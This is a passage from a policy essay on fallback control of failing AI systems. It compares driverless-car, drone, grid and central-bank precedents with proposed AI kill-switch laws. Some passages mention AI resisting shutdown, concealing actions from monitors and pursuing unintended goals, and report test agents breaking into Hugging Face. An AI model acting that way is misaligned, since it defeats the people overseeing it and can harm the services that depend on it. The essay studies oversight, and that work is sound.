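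Cars of the second kind have no user-in-charge, and for these the Act creates something very close to a fallback operator. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It will be a criminal offence to use a car when nobody is in a position to control it and no licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If this causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

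Under the department's plans, the operator might track each vehicle's location, route and load, send out support vehicles, and talk to passengers or the police. Control room staff could also advise a stuck car, for instance by identifying an object or suggesting a path around it. The department does not want this advice to be safety-critical, and the automation would make the final decisions about how the car drives. Remote driving would have a smaller role, mostly at low speed and to move a stranded car out of the way. The operator could hire other firms for some of this work but would keep ultimate legal responsibility.

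The Act does let the government require a named individual, but that person is responsible for the safety information the company gives the government, not for taking over. If the company withholds information or supplies false information, the individual also commits the offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, unless they took all reasonable precautions.

Hardly any of this is in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that, as of late July, much of the Act still depended on further regulations. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and its consultation on the draft closed only in September. Legislation.gov.uk marks the chapter on licensed operators as "prospective", and the government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated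 Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

A permit scheme for passenger services started on 15 May 2026, and it allows trials without a driver. But when Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used ordinary private hire licences. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), this means a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. The driver is therefore still the fallback operator. At that time, no operator in London had finished the first stage of the permit process.

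Germany required a human supervisor for autonomous vehicles from the start. Its Road Traffic Act, published on Gesetze im Internet, defines a vehicle's "technical supervision" as the natural person who can deactivate it and approve its driving manoeuvres while it is in operation. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company, must ensure that someone fills this role. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* explains that the supervisor might work from a control centre and may approve or specify manoeuvres or switch the vehicle off, while the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering itself. These rules don't cover remote driving, for which the government drafted separate ones.

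Germany has had this law since 2021 but still has no regular driverless service. Kellerhoff's *9 Jahre Testmodus* (2026) describes nine years of trials with self-driving buses, two showcase projects that have since closed, and a push by the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, for larger model regions. So the German role has had little testing at scale.

Both countries leave most of the ability to drive in the machine. A supervisor can help when the car gets stuck, for example by approving a path around a parked lorry, but if the driving software is at fault, the supervisor can do little except stop the car and send somebody to fetch it. That is tolerable for a taxi, because the passengers can take another one. If a health insurer followed the same model, its supervisor could approve or pause the agents but could not decide any claims.

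The third example is Part 108, a rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, which the US FAA published as a proposal on 7 August 2025. Such flights now need case-by-case waivers of rules that put a remote pilot in command of each drone. Part 108 would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating organisation, according to AirData's *Part 108*. The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA calls "the final authority" for the safe operation of all its drones, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. Flight coordinators would watch the drones in real time and intervene when necessary, and each could oversee several at once. The supervisor would qualify through training or experience, without needing an FAA certificate, Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* notes.

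This splits up the old pilot's role. The supervisor has final authority but may not be watching any particular flight, while the coordinator is watching several aircraft at once. The split may well be the only way to run a thousand delivery drones, but the company has to work out beforehand which decisions a coordinator can make alone. Otherwise, a drone in trouble will have to wait while the coordinator phones the supervisor.

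Part 108 is not yet law either. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and had a statutory deadline of 7 December.

These laws leave more room to combine a company and a natural person than they seem to. A company can staff a control room all night and pay compensation, while a person can be on duty at a known moment and know that the problem is theirs. Aviation rules have long combined the two by requiring the airline to designate a pilot in command for each flight. Part 108 and German law do something similar, and the UK could do so through its licensing rules.

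### The user cannot repair the model, and the supplier cannot run the business

The two versions run into opposite problems once the task is more complicated than driving.

If the insurer has to take over, it still depends on the developer to fix the fault, and it may have no contract with the developer. A large bank might negotiate a right to a quick repair, but a small council that accepted the developer's standard terms online has little chance of getting one.

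If the supplier has to take over, it can restore the old model but cannot clear the backlog of claims. Supplier takeover works for taxis because driving one passenger across London is much like driving the next. Claims, payrolls and benefit decisions differ from one customer to another, and the insurer was the natural choice to take over its claims because it knows how they work.

A vendor could reply that it would run a shared standby team, which is cheaper than every insurer keeping its own. Suppose it serves five insurers, each with 10,000 claims a day and 25 assessors of its own. If each person can decide 40 claims a day, a standby team of 225 could join any one insurer's assessors and handle all its claims. This works well if the insurers need help at different times. If the shared model fails, all five need the team at once, and the team and all the insurers' assessors together can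 decide only 14,000 of the 50,000 claims that arrive each day.

It is probably better to give each company the part it can do, roughly as the UK's driving law does. The self-driving entity keeps the vehicle fit to drive, and the licensed operator deals with whatever happens on the road. The Act also lets the government require them to share information with other private businesses, such as manufacturers and insurers. A similar arrangement for insurance claims would require the developer and the vendor to be able to restore an earlier model quickly, the insurer to be able to decide its urgent claims by hand, and each to tell the others promptly about a fault. The duty to report faults is the cheapest of these, and contracts often leave it out.

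### What happens between companies

The most serious objection to leaving the role with companies is that some failures would not be any company's responsibility, even if every company did its part. A company can take back only a task that it handed over. If five insurers each pass a 72-hour drill by planning to hire temporary assessors, and the same agency has promised the same people to all five, each plan would work on its own but they would fail if all five insurers needed the assessors at once.

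The same problem could arise in financial markets without any malfunction. The Treasury Committee warned that AI-driven trading could amplify "herd behaviour" in a shock because firms would be making similar automated decisions, according to National Technology's *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*. Each firm's system might sell for a reason its senior manager could defend. The resulting crash would not be a task that any company had delegated, so no company would have a duty to stop it.

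Public space raises the same difficulty. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services" for its report *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), and found no convincing plans for passengers who suffer an assault or a medical emergency in a driverless car. A robotaxi company can manage its own cars and still block an ambulance, and in San Francisco many of one company's cars stopped at once during a power cut. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones will communicate and avoid each other. Under the proposed Part 108, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Such a rule has to come from outside the companies, much as ICAO had to settle whether pilots follow the controller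 or the collision alert.

Nguyen Anh Tuan, who heads the Boston Global Forum, a think tank, argues in *Who May Command?* (2026) that developers should not be able to use technical complexity to escape responsibility, with each company in a long chain pointing to another as the one in charge. Naming a responsible person in each company removes part of that excuse. It does not help if each person looks after only their own company's part and the harm comes from how the parts fit together.

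Defenders of the company view can reasonably reply that companies already manage their dealings with one another through contracts, insurance and sector regulators, and could do the same here.

Contracts can do a lot between companies that know each other. The insurer can insist on advance notice of updates, the right to go back to an earlier version, and a phone line staffed at night. Regulators can press for such terms, and the fine in the TSB case gives a senior manager a personal reason to ask for them. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the patient without heart drugs signed nothing with the developer, nor did the other four insurers with the first.

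Insurers can sort out who pays. Under UK law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victims of a crash the car caused, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, so victims don't have to wait while companies argue. Insurers could also ask for a drill with the AI switched off before they sell a policy. They are less comfortable covering a single fault that causes thousands of claims at once, and a cautious insurer may exclude it, even though it is the event that matters most here. Even when insurers do pay, they don't process the backlog of work.

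Sector regulators are the strongest part of the reply, since they can see across companies and give orders to all of them. The UK's Critical Third Parties regime is a suitable tool. It lets the FCA and the Bank of England investigate outside firms that provide critical services to the financial sector, including AI and cloud companies, and take enforcement action against them. But the government has to designate each supplier first. According to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*, the government had designated none by January 2026, more than a year after the regime began, and the committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year.

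Even a well-used regime of this kind covers only one sector. If the same model decides insurance claims, sorts hospital referrals and pays council benefits, three regulators may each order the developer to put their own sector first, and none can tell the other two to wait.

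## The case for a public authority

Only a body with authority over all three regulators could tell two of them to wait, and in practice that means the state. No company has a duty to decide whose work to restore first when a shared model fails.

Companies also have little reason to prevent failures that would hit many of them at once. Suppose four of the five insurers run their agents on the best model available. The fifth could choose a slightly worse one and keep paying claims if the popular model failed. But it would lose a little money on every ordinary day for a benefit that goes partly to its competitors and their customers, so it will probably choose the popular model too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes an extreme case in which the major AI providers fail at the same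 time and the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them collapse too.

Voters would expect the government to deal with such a failure even if no one had given it the job. If the government will end up with the role anyway, it should take it on in advance, while it can still hire people and rehearse.

States already assign a fallback role in electricity, banking and disaster response, though the authorities that hold it differ in how much of the work they do themselves.

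### The electricity grid

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second. If a utility loses a power station, electricity flows in from its neighbours, and if that overloads the lines between them, the lines switch off automatically and the failure spreads. No single utility can see all of this. In North America, organisations called reliability coordinators each monitor one region. PJM, for example, covers all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC.

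The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for this role, and they cover all four conditions. The coordinator's operators must hold a NERC certificate. They study the next day's expected demand and outages, and they reassess the current state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They must act when reliability is at risk, and they can instruct the companies that run the lines, the power stations and the local networks. A company may refuse only if it physically can't comply or if complying would violate a safety, equipment or legal requirement. As a last resort, the coordinator can order utilities to cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power. The local utility usually chooses which neighbourhoods to cut, and tries to spare hospitals.

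PJM and NERC are private bodies whose powers come from public law, which Congress strengthened only after the 2003 blackout. So a "public authority" for AI could also be a private body that a regulator supervises.

The coordinator generates no electricity, but it can keep the lights on because other rules require companies to hold spare capacity. Grid operators must keep a reserve at least as large as the biggest single loss they could plausibly suffer, such as the failure of their largest power station, and must recover from that loss within 15 minutes. Coordinators also have a plan for restarting a dead grid, which they rehearse with the utilities twice a year.

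The reserve rule would require the five insurers to have far more people on reserve than the vendor's standby team of 225. The biggest single loss would be the shared model, which would leave 50,000 claims a day for people to decide. That takes 1,250 assessors, and the insurers have 125 between them. The missing 1,125 would cost £45 million a year, as much as the insurers saved by using the agents. A reserve for urgent claims alone, at 600 a day for each insurer, would need 75 assessors in total, which the insurers already have. A public authority could therefore reasonably require the smaller reserve, and its main job would be to check that each insurer can pick out the urgent claims without the agents.

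### The central bank

A bank lends out its depositors' money for years but promises to repay them on demand. If they all ask for their money at once, even a sound bank runs out of cash. The central bank can then act as lender of last resort, lending cash against the bank's assets until the panic passes.

The classic terms come from the journalist Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), and later writers usually summarise them as lending freely to solvent banks, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. Lending freely calms depositors, the solvency test keeps the central bank from propping up failed banks, and the collateral protects the central bank if it misjudges a borrower's solvency. The high rate discourages banks from relying on the central bank instead of keeping more cash themselves.

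Much of the benefit comes from announcing the terms in advance, because depositors who expect their bank to get cash have less reason to run. Something similar happened with government debt in 2012, when the European Central Bank set out the terms on which it would buy the bonds of euro countries in trouble. Spain's and Italy's borrowing costs fell, and the central bank never had to buy a bond under the programme.

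Borrowers also have to prepare for emergency lending. Silicon Valley Bank lost about $42 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023 and failed the next day. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had not tested its access to the Fed's emergency lending in 2022 and did not have the necessary collateral in place.

A public authority for AI could copy these terms quite closely. It might promise emergency staff to any insurer that had passed a drill, but only for urgent claims and at a price well above the normal cost of an assessor. The high price would give insurers a reason to keep their own assessors.

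A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs, but nobody can quickly produce a thousand trained assessors. Software is more like money in this respect. An authority that kept an older, tested model and enough computing power in reserve could supply all five insurers at once. That would work for the heart-drug fault, where the old model was fine, but it would be much less reassuring in a loss of control, when officials might not trust the older model either.

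### Rules for who leads when nobody was named

The third precedent deals with emergencies that nobody is responsible for at the start. In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days, and the many fire agencies struggled to work together because they used different radio frequencies, terms and chains of command. They spent the following years developing the incident command system, which the federal government later made the national standard.

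Under this system, the first qualified responder to arrive is in command. A better-qualified person who arrives later doesn't take over automatically. Any handover takes effect after the two hold a briefing. Each person reports to one supervisor, who should manage about five people. If a fire crosses a boundary, the agencies on both sides set joint objectives under a unified command.

Incident command gives someone the authority and the duty to act within minutes, and the handover briefing passes on awareness of the situation. For the heart-drug fault, a comparable rule might put the first regulator to notice it in charge until a better-placed one had been briefed and accepted the role. But incident command organises people who already know how to fight fires and have a duty to turn up. It would do less for a fault that looks like ordinary refusals, because no responder would know there was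 an incident.

The US government applied the same thinking to cyberattacks in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016. The directive divides the federal response by task. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation of the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security leads on helping victims protect their systems, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. For a significant incident, the agencies form a coordination group, as they did in December 2020 after the SolarWinds breach.

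The directive also covers keeping the victim's own operations going. A federal agency does this for itself, but when the victim is a private company, the federal government does not normally take part. In the July 2026 break-in, for example, Hugging Face could call the FBI but was responsible for keeping its own service running. So even the most developed US plan for cyber emergencies leaves private companies to resume operations themselves, which works tolerably when one company is the victim and much less well when thousands lose the same supplier.

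### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders through the head of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill therefore covers the largest developers but not the insurer, and almost certainly not the insurer's vendor. It probably also does not cover a developer that only publishes models for others to download.

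These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Any of the following would count as a covered incident:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
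- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The harm threshold is much lower than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the state laws, but the heart-drug fault might still take a long time to meet it. If the agents wrongly refuse 300 claims a day worth $200 each, the damage takes more than four years to reach $100 million, although ten deaths could come much sooner. The last item has no harm threshold. It includes behaving contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", and a lawyer could argue that refusing valid health claims qualifies. An official would then have the power to shut down a national model over a few hundred claims a day, and the main limit would be that the order must be proportionate.

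The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and to the June order that took Anthropic's models offline, but the bill may not cover either case. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The sponsors could reply that a test stops being structured once the agents leave the test environment. That seems right, but the wording should make it explicit. The June order responded to what the models could do, whereas the bill's emergency power applies only after the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred.

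A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and failure to decide counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

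Suppose the Secretary shuts down the insurer's model on a Monday. The developer appeals on Wednesday and may not get an answer until the following Monday. By then the insurer has a week's backlog of claims. The insurer cannot appeal, because the bill allows only the company that received the order to petition.

One clause does concern the work that the model was doing. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of responses, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. One of these is moving an operation that depends on the model to "a backup system or an earlier version". Going back to the earlier version is the right remedy for the heart-drug fault. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

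The clause is weak, though, because the Secretary has to consider it but could then leave it out. The four actions the bill lists for an emergency order are all ways of stopping. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could perhaps also order a return to an earlier version, but the order would still go to the developer. It would be up to the insurer to build its own backup, and the bill doesn't cover the insurer.

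The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Another proposed federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also include a power to stop dangerous models. Three House members released an outline of it on 19 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

### California's plan

California may move sooner. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety rules, bringing back the kill switch he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with four outside experts and consulted the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

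The plan would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to prepare verified procedures for containing their models, and the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing from training to deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would consist of graduated interventions, and that companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours in most cases and imminent catastrophic risks within 24.

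The state would use the power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That makes the state a backup to the developer, a bit like an airline dispatcher who may declare an emergency alone only when the captain can't be reached. This order is sensible, but in July OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, so the state would have had no refusal to respond to. The plan's reporting deadlines and independent testing would help a little, since they are the parts that could alert the state to a problem early.

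Like the SAFE AI Act outline, the plan doesn't define an emergency. Bureau of AI notes that whoever holds the power would have to decide what counts as one under pressure. It also advises companies that use someone else's model to work out how an order shutting down that model would affect their operations. None of the recommendations that Lost Coast Outpost lists would require companies to do this.

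The plan has a reasonable chance of becoming law in some form. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

### The British amendment

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel sought to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add a similar power. Computer Weekly reports that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed him, and that Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs also signed the amendment. Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

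*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations letting a minister shut down a data centre or just the AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would need the equipment to carry out an order, a secure line to the minister and regular emergency exercises. If officials stepped in because an operator was breaking these rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the action or award compensation.

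The drills are a strength, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent, but they rehearse only receiving and carrying out a shutdown. The amendment deals with resuming only when the operator wants to restart the data centre, and requires the operator to first report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cause the kind of disruption to essential services that the power is meant to prevent.

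The amendment has almost certainly failed. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government had rejected the idea by 11 September. On 19 October it proposed a narrower amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the government's majority there makes a revival of the kill switch unlikely.

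Under a less dramatic part of the bill, technology providers could have to tell their customers about significant cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This part may do more for companies that depend on AI. A bad model update like the insurer's probably wouldn't count as a significant cyber incident, but a similar duty for AI faults would address the gap between companies.

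### RAND and Chatham House

Two research institutes have studied what a government would need before it could use such powers well. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, train staff with regular exercises, and prepare containment measures that work quickly, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

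Somani and colleagues' recommendations are mostly about awareness, which is the right place to start. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, in which case a legal power to order a shutdown would be of little use. But the recommendations don't put anyone in command, so a government could adopt all of them and still have several agencies waiting for one another to act.

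In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving formal roles in a crisis to AI safety or security institutes, the government bodies in several countries that test AI models and already work with the developers. Governments would prepare emergency powers in advance, such as the power to demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system. These powers would take effect automatically when pre-defined conditions were met, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Teams of experts from allied countries would help with diagnosis and response.

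The automatic trigger is the most useful idea here because it removes the moment when each official wonders whether the situation is bad enough to act. It could misfire, so its conditions would have to be measurable, such as a hospital system being down for six hours.

The paper's evidence comes from past crises. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because the harm hit the major powers alike, capable institutions already existed, people understood the problem, and authority was concentrated. Most of these conditions were missing in the response to COVID-19. These cases are mainly about whether good international rules follow a crisis, so they are weaker evidence on who should take control during one. They do support preparing early, and preparation for AI crises is far behind. Central banks and grid operators have decades of practice, while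 the AI safety institutes are a few years old and have mostly done research and testing.

### Power to stop, and little power to resume

The table scores the five proposals against the four conditions.

| Proposal | Authority | Situational awareness | Ability | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal orders to the largest developers, after an incident | Reports within 15 days; power to demand documents | Developers must be able to stop; backups are optional | Official may act |
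| California's plan | State orders, if a company won't act | Reports within 24 or 48 hours; independent testing | Developers must show they can stop | State may act |
| Sobel's amendment | Minister can shut down UK data centres or the AI in them | Secure lines to data centres; reports on possible causes every six months | Data centres must rehearse stopping | Minister may act, then must tell Parliament |
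| RAND, by Somani and colleagues | No new powers | Agreed warning signs; perhaps compulsory reports | Developers prepare and rehearse containment | Reporting only |
| Chatham House, by Wilkinson and colleagues | Emergency powers with automatic triggers | Data requests; outside monitoring; expert networks | Kill switches, patches and expert teams | Formal crisis role for safety institutes |

The proposals mostly grant power to stop AI systems and barely address resuming service. The main exception is the backup clause in the US bill. The patches in the Chatham House paper are a partial exception, because a patched model can return to service.

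The proposals also do little to require action, and only Chatham House's formal crisis role comes close to a duty. A reliability coordinator must act when the grid is in danger, whereas these bills only permit ministers and secretaries to act. Those officials can expect blame for an unnecessary shutdown, while nobody can easily prove that a shutdown they failed to order would have helped.

Supporters of these proposals can fairly reply that they are mainly worried about a loss of control or an attack, where stopping the model comes first, and that other laws can deal with the unfinished work. But no law connects the shutdown to that work. The official who orders a shutdown would have no list of who depends on the model, and the companies that depend on it would have no obligation to be ready.

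Governments have sometimes kept the means to take over a task themselves. During the British firefighters' strikes of 2002 and 2003, around 19,000 members of the armed forces provided emergency cover, many of them in Green Goddesses, fire engines from the 1950s that the government had kept in storage. The military crews were slower and worse equipped than the regular brigades, but they answered emergency calls. This arrangement depended on stored engines, a large disciplined workforce, and a task that soldiers could learn in a few weeks of training. A similar arrangement might work for deciding the most urgent health claims, but it is much less likely to work for medical referrals.

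For most tasks, the grid is probably the better model. A public authority would track which essential services depend on which AI models, require each service to keep enough trained people for its urgent work, and test them, rather than employ its own reserve of assessors for every industry. In an emergency, it could order a developer to restore an earlier version of a model and decide who gets spare staff and computing power first. None of the five proposals contains all of this, but the AI Kill Switch Act could provide some of it if its backup clause were compulsory and also covered essential services that use AI.

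### Authority stops at the border

A reliability coordinator has authority over a defined part of the grid, but AI services can cross national borders. A developer in California may serve an insurer in Leeds from a data centre in Ireland, and no national authority covers all three.

The UK government rejected the kill switch on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument about attacks, because a hostile agent can reach British systems from anywhere, but a poor one about British services that go wrong, since a minister who could stop the AI in a British data centre would stop the harm it was doing there. The government also seems to have become less resigned to the limits of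 its reach. Its October amendment would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. It is unclear how the government would enforce these powers against an unwilling American company.

A shutdown order also does harm abroad. If the US government used the AI Kill Switch Act against a developer, insurers in Leeds would lose their agents at the same time as insurers in Ohio. The developer would have to notify them where practicable, but no British official would have a say in the decision.

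Central banks have dealt with a similar problem through swap lines. In 2008 banks in Europe needed dollars, which only the Federal Reserve can create. The Fed lent dollars to the European central banks, which lent them on to their own banks and took the risk that those banks wouldn't repay. A similar agreement for AI might require a country that orders a shutdown to give its partners' regulators early notice and, where it is safe, to keep an older version of the system running for their essential services. The UK and the US could agree on this without a treaty, and the network of safety institutes could run it.

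China and the US are the harder pair, because most of the leading developers are in these two countries and their governments trust each other very little. But after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking that both sides comply.

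Of the four conditions, a communication channel provides only some awareness, but that can matter a great deal. A working telephone line between Karlsruhe and Zurich might have prevented the Überlingen collision. If Chinese AI agents accidentally broke into an American hospital network, a quick call could get them switched off and keep officials from treating the accident as an attack.

But Zurich had a controller on duty who could have turned the aircraft. American grid coordinators also have a rule that if they disagree about whether there is an emergency, they operate as though there is one. Washington and Beijing have announced no such rule. If Beijing called tomorrow about an American model, the official who answered would have no US law written for ordering the developer to stop it, and nobody to call about taking over the work it had been doing.

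## The case against designating a single operator

Nobody in Washington or Beijing has the job of taking back control from a failing AI system, and some people think nobody should. These critics generally accept that AI systems will fail, but they doubt that a designated operator would make the failures less harmful. Some think no operator could know enough to take over, and others prefer automatic stops. Some fear the power an operator would hold, and some expect that a society dependent on AI would be unable to use that power.

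The objections that the office would be too powerful and that it would be powerless are in some tension, but both could be true. It might be powerful against a law-abiding company and powerless against an escaped AI agent.

### Nobody knows enough

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version of the knowledge objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that a planning board could never collect the facts it needed to run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets, as some economists believed it could. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which lorry is about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which surplus stock could cover a gap in supplies. They often can't put this knowledge into words, or can't pass it on before it goes out of date. Hayek concluded that the people who have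 the knowledge should make the decisions.

Prices coordinate what these people do. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Something similar might happen if the model that the five insurers share failed. The insurers would bid for temporary assessors, pay would rise, and retired assessors would return to work without an official having to find them. A pharmacist in Leeds would know, as a national operator would not, which customer had two days of heart tablets left, and might be able to lend him a week's supply.

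Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI may weaken Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data that a central office can copy, so Walmart's analysts may now know more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than the local shopkeeper does. It also lets one decision-maker process far more information than a human mind could.

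They put this into a model that compares a head office owning all the shops in a chain with local managers owning their own. One number in it, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when the head office coordinates the shops (1 means no gain). Another, α, is the share of that effort's value that the manager could achieve without the head office. If local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, local ownership always does better. If it can, and there are two managers, head-office ownership is certain to do better when

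λ > 1 + 3α.

Suppose there are N shops but the head office can keep track of only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Applied loosely to an operator overseeing five insurers, with α at 0.2, this gives a threshold of 6.5 without AI, if the operator can follow only one insurer, and 1.3 with AI, if it can follow all five. Central control is sure to be better only when coordination multiplies the value of each insurer's efforts by more than the threshold.

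The model describes ownership in ordinary trading, so it is only a rough guide to emergencies. But it shows a problem with using AI to answer Hayek. The operator can follow five insurers because AI reads the data. If the operator depends on the AI model that has just failed, K falls to what people can manage without it, and the threshold returns to 6.5. A fallback operator would therefore need a separate system, preferably from another developer, to keep following the insurers during the failure.

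Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that still favour local decisions. Machines learn least about rare cases, and local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods, when people have to react quickly to their immediate circumstances. Both conditions apply, almost by definition, to a new kind of AI fault.

The bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies illustrates a cost of centralising. In the 1980s it built a system that told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make it. The system may have increased sales, but a manager who has never planned a day's baking is a poor fallback when it goes down.

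Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while organisations work out how to use it. They want societies to build resilience through many protections controlled by different parties, and they warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would create single points of failure. For example, a model often can't distinguish a phishing email it is writing from an ordinary business email, because the harm depends on who sends it and why. Spam filters, web browsers and trained staff are better defences. Inside organisations, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls such as monitoring, narrow permissions for AI systems and automatic fail-safes, none of which needs a national operator. This advice does not depend on their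 forecast of slow change, and faster change may make having many defences even more necessary.

The case against a single operator depends on the defences being independent. Suppose five separate checks each miss one bad model update in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all five will miss the same bad update one time in 100,000. But if all five run on one model with a blind spot that affects one bad update in fifty, they will all miss at least that share. Each company chooses its own check, and probably none knows what the other four run on.

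I think the best reply to the knowledge objection is that some of the important facts are local and others are visible only from the centre. The pharmacist knows about the tablets but doesn't know that a developer changed a model overnight, or that four other insurers have the same fault. He can't learn this from prices either, and rising pay for assessors would draw them to the insurer with the most money, which may not have the sickest patients. The electricity grid already divides the work this way, with a coordinator ordering a power cut and the local utility choosing the neighbourhoods. An operator for AI could likewise leave each insurer to decide which claims are urgent, and concentrate on who depends on which model.

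### Stops that need no decision

An operator who knew enough would still have to notice the problem and be willing to act. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to use a kill switch, perhaps before they had all the information. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, added that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because shutting a system down costs them money and may help their competitors.

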